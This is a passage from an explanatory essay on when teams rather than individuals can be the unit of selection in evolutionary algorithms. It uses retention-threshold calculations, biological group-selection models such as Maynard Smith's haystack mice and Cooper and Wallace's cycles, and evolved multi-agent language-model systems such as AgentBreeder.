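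Two further experiments give all agents the same instructions, which was the main feature of Wang and colleagues' successful design. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026), six agents follow one written set of rules while gathering resources for two building projects. A program scores the whole society on productivity, survival and lack of conflict, then copies and alters the rule sets that score well. The best evolved rules scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for rules that only asked agents to be helpful, harmless and honest.

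Most of this gain probably had little to do with altruism. Every ten turns, the simulation removes the agent that has deposited the fewest resources, so depositing helps the agent itself as well as the projects. Under the highest-priority evolved rule, agents carrying resources must deposit them before moving on or communicating. Agents under the simpler rules already avoided conflict completely and survived at the same rate, so the whole improvement came from higher productivity.

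Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, returns to Cleanup with ten players that all run the same program. A language model writes the program and revises it three times, using feedback on its performance. Because only this one program is revised, there is no population for selection to act on. The model is instructed to maximise the average return per player, which ranks programs in the same order as the total return when the number of players is fixed.

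An average return is enough for choosing between two finished programs, but not always for revising one, because too few cleaners and too many can produce the same low return but need opposite corrections. When Gallego also gave the models measures such as how equally the players had shared the rewards, the total return with one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose by 54 per cent. That model then wrote programs that assign more players to cleaning as pollution increases. The program can use each player's number to choose its job, so identical copies can divide the work, and the next version inherits this division of labour.

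## How long a team must last to be the unit selected

Gallego's ten players could pass on a division of labour because they all ran the same program. A good team of five different agents has successors only if enough of its members stay together when the evolutionary program copies them. They don't all have to stay together every time, and we can calculate how many need to.

### A threshold for good line-ups

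Suppose each new team in the orchard has one main parent team, and the program chooses better teams as parents more often. For each of the five places, the program copies the corresponding member of the parent team with probability f, which we call retention. Otherwise it fills the place with a copy of an agent drawn from the whole population. The program reshuffles teams fully when f = 0 and copies them whole when f = 1.

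For an additive trait, the slope on the main parent team is simply f. If the parent team averages 25 apples per agent in a population that averages 20, each place in the new team has an expected value of 25 with probability f and 20 otherwise. With f = 0.8, we expect the new team to average 24, which keeps 80 per cent of the parent's advantage. (Bourrat's slope is larger by (1 − f)/n, because it applies when we already know that one member came from the parent team.)

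Combinations survive less well. If a team is good because of k particular members, the program must retain all k of them, which happens with probability f^k. Let w be the fitness of such a team relative to the average, so that it founds w new teams while an average team founds one. Of those w teams, w·f^k contain the whole combination. The combination therefore spreads only if

w·f^k > 1.

With f = 0.8 and k = 5, 33 per cent of the new teams keep all five members, so the original team must be about 3.05 times as fit as average to avoid dying out. The best orchard team scored twice the average. If it needed all five of its members, its line-up would die out unless retention were above 87 per cent.

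| Retention | 2 members matter | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 2.87 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

The entries are the relative fitness that a line-up must exceed in order to spread.

### What the threshold assumes

The formula treats the places as independent, and this assumption matters. The three programs in the next table all retain four members in five on average and have a slope of 0.8 for an additive trait, but they differ greatly in how often a combination survives.

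| How the program makes a new team | A pair survives | All five survive |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces each member with a probability of 20% | 64% | 33% |
| Replaces exactly one member | 60% | 0% |
| Copies 80% of teams whole and reshuffles the rest | 80% | 80% |

In the last case, a combination of five needs a relative fitness of only 1.25. An experimenter can therefore preserve more line-ups by concentrating the changes in a few teams and leaving the others intact. Team heritability measured on an additive trait would not show the difference.

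The formula also leaves out chance reassembly, in which a newcomer happens to be the agent the team needed. Leaving it out is reasonable while the combination is rare, but less so once it has spread. In the example with five different roles, failed teams leave no copies, so every parent team is complete and the five types are equally common among the copies. With f = 0.8, a new team then has all five roles 43 per cent of the time, counting lucky replacements, compared with 3.8 per cent under full reshuffling.

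Even a line-up that passes the threshold may stay uncommon. If one line-up always scores four times as much as any other, its relative fitness falls as it spreads, because it raises the average score. It stops spreading when the program breaks up its teams as fast as selection multiplies them. Without chance reassembly, this happens at about 10 per cent of teams when f = 0.8, or 45 per cent when f = 0.9.

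A new line-up can also die out by chance. If a team leaves 1.2 intact successors on average, and the number varies as in random draws, its line dies out about 69 per cent of the time. Always carrying the best team over unchanged can reduce this risk. Inexact copying raises the threshold, because a mutation can spoil a combination as easily as a new member can.

### Linked genes and copying errors

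A chromosome presents the same problem, with genes in place of teammates. If neighbouring genes separate with probability R, a run of k genes stays together with probability (1 − R)^(k − 1), because there are k − 1 gaps between them. In the hitchhiking simulations by Santos and Szathmáry, a gene for altruism sat among 16 or more other genes. With 16 neighbours, the whole chromosome stays intact 98 per cent of the time when R = 0.001 and 19 per cent of the time when R = 0.1.

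The helping gene always disappeared quickly when R was 0.1 or more. In one run with eight neighbours and no recombination, the population settled into three types of chromosome, one of which carried the helping gene and made up 28 per cent of the total.

The chemist Manfred Eigen derived a threshold of the same form in the 1970s for molecules that copy themselves. If a molecule has L letters and each is copied correctly with probability q, the whole copy is perfect with probability q^L. The molecule must outgrow its competitors by a factor of more than 1/q^L, or errors will destroy its sequence faster than selection can restore it. For a given growth advantage, this limits the length of the sequence.

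In teams, the limit applies to the number of members who must stay together:

k < ln w / ln(1/f).

A team that is twice as fit as average can preserve a combination of three members when f = 0.8, and of six when f = 0.9. The comparison with molecular copying isn't exact, because most copying errors in a well-adapted molecule are harmful, while a newcomer to a team comes from a population that selection has already improved. For additive traits, newcomers from other good teams allowed reshuffled teams to overtake intact ones.

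### Mixing only now and then

A program can also copy teams whole for several rounds between mixings. If it mixes every g-th round and retains each member with probability f, a line-up spreads when w^g·f^k > 1. With f = 0.8 and k = 5, the fitness w must exceed 3.05 if the program mixes every round, 1.75 if it mixes every second round, 1.25 if every fifth and 1.12 if every tenth.

How long a team lasts is counted here in rounds of copying rather than games played. The foraging robots kept the same teammates for ten trials, which made their team scores more reliable, but mixed teams broke up before the next generation and so left no successors as teams.

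If the occasional mixing is complete (f = 0), no line-up survives it, but selection can still act on whole teams between mixes and make good ones common again each time. Suppose that teams with all five roles score twice as much as the others, and that the five types are equally common after a mix. These teams then start at 3.8 per cent of the total. If the program copies teams whole, they reach 56 per cent after five rounds and 98 per cent after ten, and the next mix returns them to 3.8 per cent.

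### Mice in haystacks

The gains from costly help can survive a complete mix, unlike those from a set of five roles, because a helper still helps in any team. John Maynard Smith modelled this in 1964 with an imaginary species of mouse that lives in haystacks. In Prosocial World's retelling, *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8 Anatomy of a Model*, a single fertilised female colonises each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice disperse, mate across the whole population and colonise new haystacks. Aggressive mice outcompete docile ones within a haystack but make it less productive.

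Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, gives an equivalent version of the haystack model in which two mice found each haystack and reproduce asexually. If either founder is aggressive, only aggressive mice remain at harvest time. Suppose a haystack with an aggressive founder produces 10 mice and one with two docile founders produces 25.

| Founder | With a docile partner | With an aggressive partner |
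|---|---|---|
| Docile | 12.5 descendants | 0 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 5 |

A docile founder does better than an aggressive one only if its partner is also docile. With random pairing, docile mice therefore increase if they make up more than two thirds of the population, and otherwise disappear. If two docile founders produced fewer than 20 mice, an aggressive founder would do better with either partner, and docile mice could never increase. So a long stay in the haystack can preserve docility once it is common, but it doesn't explain how docility became common.

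That pessimism comes partly from an extreme assumption. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9 Anatomy of a Model Continued* points out that the docile gene has the greatest possible disadvantage within haystacks, because a single aggressive gene among the founders eliminates it before the mice disperse. Most forms of help put the helper at a much smaller disadvantage.

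Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel relaxed the assumption in 1976 with a model in which founding groups can be any size and the growth rates of both types depend on the current share of cooperators. Bergstrom reports their result for help whose benefits add up. If groups last only a short time, cooperators win when b/n > c and lose when b/n < c, as in reshuffled teams. If groups last long enough and b > c, all-cooperator and all-defector populations are both stable. A lone defector that joins a group of cooperators does well at first, but its descendants eventually fill the group and slow the group's growth, so over a long enough period it leaves fewer descendants than it would have as a cooperator.

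In nature, groups rarely all dissolve at once. Bergstrom also describes models in which groups die out at different times and exchange migrants. Cooperation is more likely to persist in these models when each group has few founders, migration is rare, and selfish groups die out much more often than cooperative ones. Schonmann and colleagues use a framework in which efficient groups may grow faster and split, and find that altruism can spread even when many individuals migrate at random.

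### A cycle worked through

Fletcher and Zwick (2004) showed in *Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups* that strong altruism can evolve if random groups last for more than one generation. Altruists lose ground in the first generation, but their gains in the second can more than make up for it. They thus challenged the view that strong altruism needs some special way for altruists to find one another.

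Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, studied a similar process with equations that are easy to follow. Each agent meets a random member of its group. An altruist gives its partner b units and loses c. This is strong altruism, because the altruist gets none of its own help back. Every agent also receives a fixed amount from elsewhere. An agent's total is the number of copies it leaves. The copies stay in the group, so successful groups grow. Mutation switches 1 per cent of agents from one type to the other each generation.

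This example uses groups of four founders with b = 3, c = 1 and a fixed amount of 1, and half the founders are altruists. With very many groups, Cooper and Wallace's equations give the following shares of altruists in the whole population.

| Generations since founding | Altruists | Generations since founding | Altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6 | 72% |
| 1 | 38% | 7 | 76% |
| 2 | 36% | 8 | 73% |
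| 3 | 40% | 9 | 67% |
| 4 | 48% | 10 | 58% |
| 5 | 61% | 11 | 47% |

Altruists make up a smaller share of the population than at the start if the groups mix after one to four generations, a larger share if they mix after five to ten, and a smaller share again if they mix after eleven. Cooper and Wallace found the same range of five to ten in their simulations. When they mixed the groups every eight generations, the share of altruists settled into a repeating cycle between about 65 and 81 per cent.

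The recovery comes mainly from the few groups, one in sixteen, that happen to start with four altruists. These groups nearly triple in size every generation, so by the seventh generation they contain 92 per cent of all agents. But mutation keeps adding selfish agents, which do better than their groupmates and eventually slow the growth of even the best groups. This is why waiting too long to reshuffle also fails. Cohen and Eshel's model has no such upper limit because it has no mutation, so a group founded only by cooperators stays that way.

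Cooper and Wallace say that groups made up entirely of altruists don't drive this cycle, because mutation prevents them from lasting. That is true of lasting groups, but a group need only start with four altruists to drive it. Fletcher and Zwick report that altruism can increase even in a model that excludes such groups, so these groups are not always essential.

The workable range of team lifetimes depends on group size and b/c. It runs from 2 to 15 generations in groups of five with b/c = 10, but only from 7 to 10 in groups of eight with b/c = 6. Larger random groups differ less from one another, as in the orchard.

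An evolutionary program could imitate this cycle by copying agents within their own teams for several rounds, letting successful teams grow, and then reshuffling all the agents into new teams. It would need room for a population that, in the example, multiplies more than a hundredfold in seven generations before the program cuts it back. Team credit would often be simpler, and under it help spreads from the first round whenever b > c.

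### Is this just delayed assortment?

Santos and Szathmáry object that groups lasting several generations only delay the assortment that strong altruism needs. The groups form at random, but altruists soon end up among the descendants of altruists. Bergstrom observes the same in Cohen and Eshel's model, where the members of an old group tend to share ancestors.

In the cycle above, ignoring mutation, helping spreads in a given generation if the share of altruists among an altruist's groupmates exceeds the share among a selfish agent's groupmates by more than c/b, which here is a third.

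| Generations since founding | Among an altruist's groupmates | Among a selfish agent's groupmates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 56% | 26% | 30 points |
| 2 | 65% | 20% | 46 points |

After one generation the difference is still slightly too small, so the altruists' share falls a little further. After two generations it is large enough, and their share starts to rise. An experimenter could get the same effect in one generation by sorting the founders. Cooper and Wallace calculate that if every possible mix of altruists and selfish agents were equally common among the groups, altruism would spread in one generation whenever b > 3c.

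The objection correctly describes what happens, and Fletcher and Zwick don't deny it. They claim that the assortment needs no mechanism beyond time, so nobody has to recognise altruists or place relatives together. They say the result holds even when kin selection is ruled out. In *Theories and Models of the Evolution of Altruism*, Fletcher adds that every theory of altruism relies on assortment, so relying on it can't disqualify any one theory.

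It is also hard to decide when to count what a helper loses by helping. Over the first four generations of the cycle, again without mutation, the average altruistic founder leaves 11.5 descendants and the average selfish one leaves 10.5. Help that is strongly altruistic in every generation has therefore left the average helper with more descendants by the end. A founder with three altruistic companions leaves 81 descendants if it is altruistic and 57 if it is selfish, but a founder with only two leaves 3.7 if it is altruistic and 6.9 if it is selfish. Bergstrom uses this way of counting to reconcile lasting groups with what he calls the "Iron Rule of Selfishness". Under this rule, cooperation cannot survive random grouping if each founder would leave more descendants by defecting, whatever its companions do. That condition no longer holds in groups that last long enough.

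Fletcher takes such cases as evidence that the label depends on where the theorist draws the line. An experimenter doesn't need to settle the label but does need to choose how many generations to count, because a program that scores agents after one generation will discard altruists that would have been ahead after five.

### Teams that outlive their members

So far a team has counted as the same team only if it kept the same agents. A football club or a company can replace everyone and remain recognisably itself, because newcomers take over existing jobs and learn the local way of doing them. The retention model can allow for this. Suppose that a newcomer takes over its predecessor's role correctly with probability s. The chance that a place keeps its role is then

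f + (1 − f)s.

With f = 0.8 and s = 0.5, this comes to 0.9. An organisation of five roles then survives 59 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent, so it has to be only 1.69 times as fit as average instead of 3.05 times. If every newcomer learns its role (s = 1), the organisation survives even when the program replaces every member at once.

The flexible agents in the five-role example achieved this by carrying the rule from team to team. Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks achieved it for a disposition to help. But a rule can also belong to one team. Suppose each newcomer to a pair goes to whichever gate its partner already uses. Pairs that use the better south gate then keep using it after losing a member. Selection among pairs can then spread the south habit, which it couldn't do when random pairing left the north habit in the majority.

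Bergstrom describes the same mechanism in human societies. When people meet repeatedly and punish those who break the rules, many different norms can be stable, including poor ones. Groups with better norms may grow more or be imitated more, and selection within groups doesn't oppose this, because following the local norm is in each member's interest. The process can be slow. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used extinction rates of groups in New Guinea to estimate that a rare but advantageous cultural trait would need 500 to 1,000 years to replace a common one. Boyd and Richerson later showed that such a trait could spread much faster if people sometimes copied successful neighbouring groups.

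Paul Smaldino, who studies cultural evolution, argued that human groups can have emergent traits, which come from the way their members are organised, and that a group can be cohesive enough to count as an interactor. Taylor and Bryson (2014), in *Replicators, Lineages and Interactors*, largely support his conclusion but think he needs to say what forms the lineage. It could be a set of people in one place, such as a village, or a set of practices, such as those that make up physics. These don't always go together, since a village can change its practices and a practice can spread to other villages.

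They reserve "cultural group selection" for changes in how common each type of group is, and "cultural evolution" for changes in the practices themselves. The number of people in a culture doesn't measure how well adapted it is. They would not call Inuit culture less adapted than Roman culture just because there were once more Romans.

Taylor and Bryson illustrate the difference with a simulation of agents that can share knowledge about food. When two communities meet, each learns what the other knows, and the population briefly surges. But the agents' lifespans and rate of communication haven't changed, so later generations can't keep all the extra knowledge. Taylor and Bryson therefore don't count the surge as evolution. The tendency to share knowledge does evolve in the simulation, because agents that share tend to live near relatives who also share, and so outcompete those that don't.

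Artificial teams call for the same caution, because a team that improves after swapping two members with another team may only have been lucky in the exchange. Before concluding that selection produced a better organisation, an experimenter would have to find what passes that organisation on and check that later members still follow it. It may be passed on by an agent, a written rule or a database entry, each of which can be copied into teams that share no members with the original.

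### Algorithms that copy line-ups

Some evolutionary algorithms store a good combination as a list. In the 1990s, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen developed one called SANE, which evolves neural networks from a population of individual neurons. A second population contains "blueprints", each listing the neurons that make up one network. The program scores a blueprint by how well its network performs, and a neuron by how well the networks that contain it perform.

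This lets selection act on both neurons and combinations of neurons. A neuron that is useful in many networks can spread, as in a fully reshuffled population, while a blueprint preserves a set of neurons that worked well together. In the orchard example, the program would keep its 1,000 agents and add a population of team sheets. It could then copy a successful team sheet instead of copying the agents individually and relying on chance to reunite them.

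A blueprint preserves a team only if the neurons it lists survive. If a blueprint lists eight neurons and the program replaces a random tenth of all neurons between rounds, all eight survive 43 per cent of the time. Selection improves these odds because neurons in good networks score well and are less likely to be replaced.

Researchers in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, have also bred whole teams as single individuals. Each genome is a list of programs, one for each place in the team. The experimenter can let two parent teams exchange only programs from the same place, so that a defender never replaces an attacker. If a new team takes each of its five programs from either parent with equal probability, retention is 0.5 and a combination of five survives only 3 per cent of the time, or more often if the parents already share some programs. Such algorithms therefore usually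 need to make some teams without this mixing to keep combinations of that size.

A team kept whole can carry a weak member for generations if the others are good enough, as the additive example showed. Selecting members separately removes weak ones, but it may produce five agents that are all good at the same thing and fail in the same situations.

Terence Soule and colleagues designed the orthogonal evolution of teams to combine the strengths of both approaches. The algorithm alternates between treating the population as a set of teams and as a set of members grouped by their place in the team. Good agents can spread into other teams when the algorithm selects members, and a team of complementary agents has an advantage over a team of five similar ones when it selects teams.

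The retention model gives a rough guide to how few members each member step should replace. If each member step replaces a fifth of a team's members at random and each team step copies whole line-ups, a combination of five must be at least 1.75 times as fit as average over the two steps to persist. If the member steps reshuffle everyone, no combination survives for long, and the algorithm depends on agents that work well with many partners.

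The member steps also need a score for each agent. If the program reserves one place for clearing, clearers compete only with each other, as in cooperative coevolution, but they would all score zero on their own harvests. The program would have to measure each clearer's contribution in another way, for example by how much the team's harvest falls without it.

### Evolved teams of language models

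Line-ups are easier to copy when the agents are language models. Several agents can run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, so a whole team may fit in a few pages of text and code. Recent systems differ mainly in how much of that text passes to the next round as a unit.

Rosser and Foerster's AgentBreeder (2025) evolves scaffolds, the code that specifies which agents exist, what each is told and how they exchange messages. The program scores each scaffold as a whole and uses a language model to alter or combine successful ones, so a good arrangement of roles can be passed on in modified form. This is close to selection of teams in the full sense, because some scaffolds leave more descendants than others.

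The threshold still applies to the changes the rewriting model makes. If the model changes each of five instructions with a probability of 20 per cent, only about a third of the daughters keep all five. An experimenter can limit the damage by asking for one change at a time, but then every daughter differs from its parent, so a combination that needs all five instructions is lost unless the program also keeps the parent. Keeping the parent is easy, since a text file can stay in the population indefinitely.

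Other systems copy individual agents, as in the experiments by Pilgrim and colleagues and by Willis and colleagues. This can spread instructions that work well with most partners, but it doesn't preserve a group whose members depend on one another.

A third kind of system pools experience. Group-Evolving Agents (2026) treats a group of agents as the unit that evolves and lets its members learn from the records of one another's attempts. EVOCHAMBER's shared store lets agents learn from the records of earlier teams. In both systems, knowledge about good combinations can outlast the team that discovered it, but a later team has to find and apply it.

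| System | What passes to the next round | What happens to a good line-up |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBreeder | The whole scaffold, with changes | It leaves altered copies |
| EvoTeam | The team, its roster and its rules | It persists but seldom multiplies |
| Kumar and colleagues | One set of rules for everyone | The rules survive, whoever follows them |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | One agent's prompt | There are no teams to preserve |
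| Willis and colleagues | One user's model and attitude | It breaks up |
| EVOCHAMBER | Updated agents and a shared store | It breaks up, but leaves a record |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Agents changed by pooled experience | Its members' discoveries spread through the group |

"Group evolution" can therefore mean several things. A shared store resembles the lineage of practices that Taylor and Bryson describe, while a copied scaffold is closer to a village that founds another village. If a system improves because of its store, a new team with access to that store should perform almost as well as the old one. If the improvement depends on the scaffold, agents that have read the same records but are arranged differently should do worse.

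### Four questions for any training scheme

A reader can work out what a training scheme is able to preserve by asking four questions about it.

1. What does the program copy: an agent, part of an agent, a set of rules or a whole team?
2. Whose score decides how many copies it makes?
3. How much of a line-up survives each round of copying, and how many rounds pass between mixes?
4. Does the trait depend on particular partners, or does it work in most teams?

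The answers to the first three are usually in the code. The table applies them to some of the schemes described so far.

| Scheme | Copied | Scored | Line-up that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed robot teams, team selection | One robot | Its team | Almost none |
| Capture the Flag | One agent and its internal rewards | The agent's estimated effect on team results | None |
| Shared reward networks | One reward network and, separately, one policy | The team for the network, the player for the policy | None, but all teammates share the network |
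| SANE | Neurons and blueprints | The networks they form | As much as the blueprint and its neurons preserve |
| AgentBreeder | A whole scaffold | The scaffold | All of it except what the rewriting changes |

The fourth question needs an experiment in which two good teams swap the members in one position and then both play many more games. If the trait is additive, one team may gain and the other lose, but their combined score stays the same. If the combined score falls, at least one of the two swapped agents contributed more with its old partners.

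Exchanging members who do the same job tests whether a team needs a particular agent, while exchanging a clearer for a gatherer tests whether it needs the role. If only the second exchange harms the team, its members can be replaced freely as long as someone fills each role. If the first exchange harms it, the team needs the agents themselves, and the experimenter can estimate how many by repeating the exchange in other positions. If three members matter and the program retains each with a probability of 0.8, the line-up has to be about twice as fit as average to spread.
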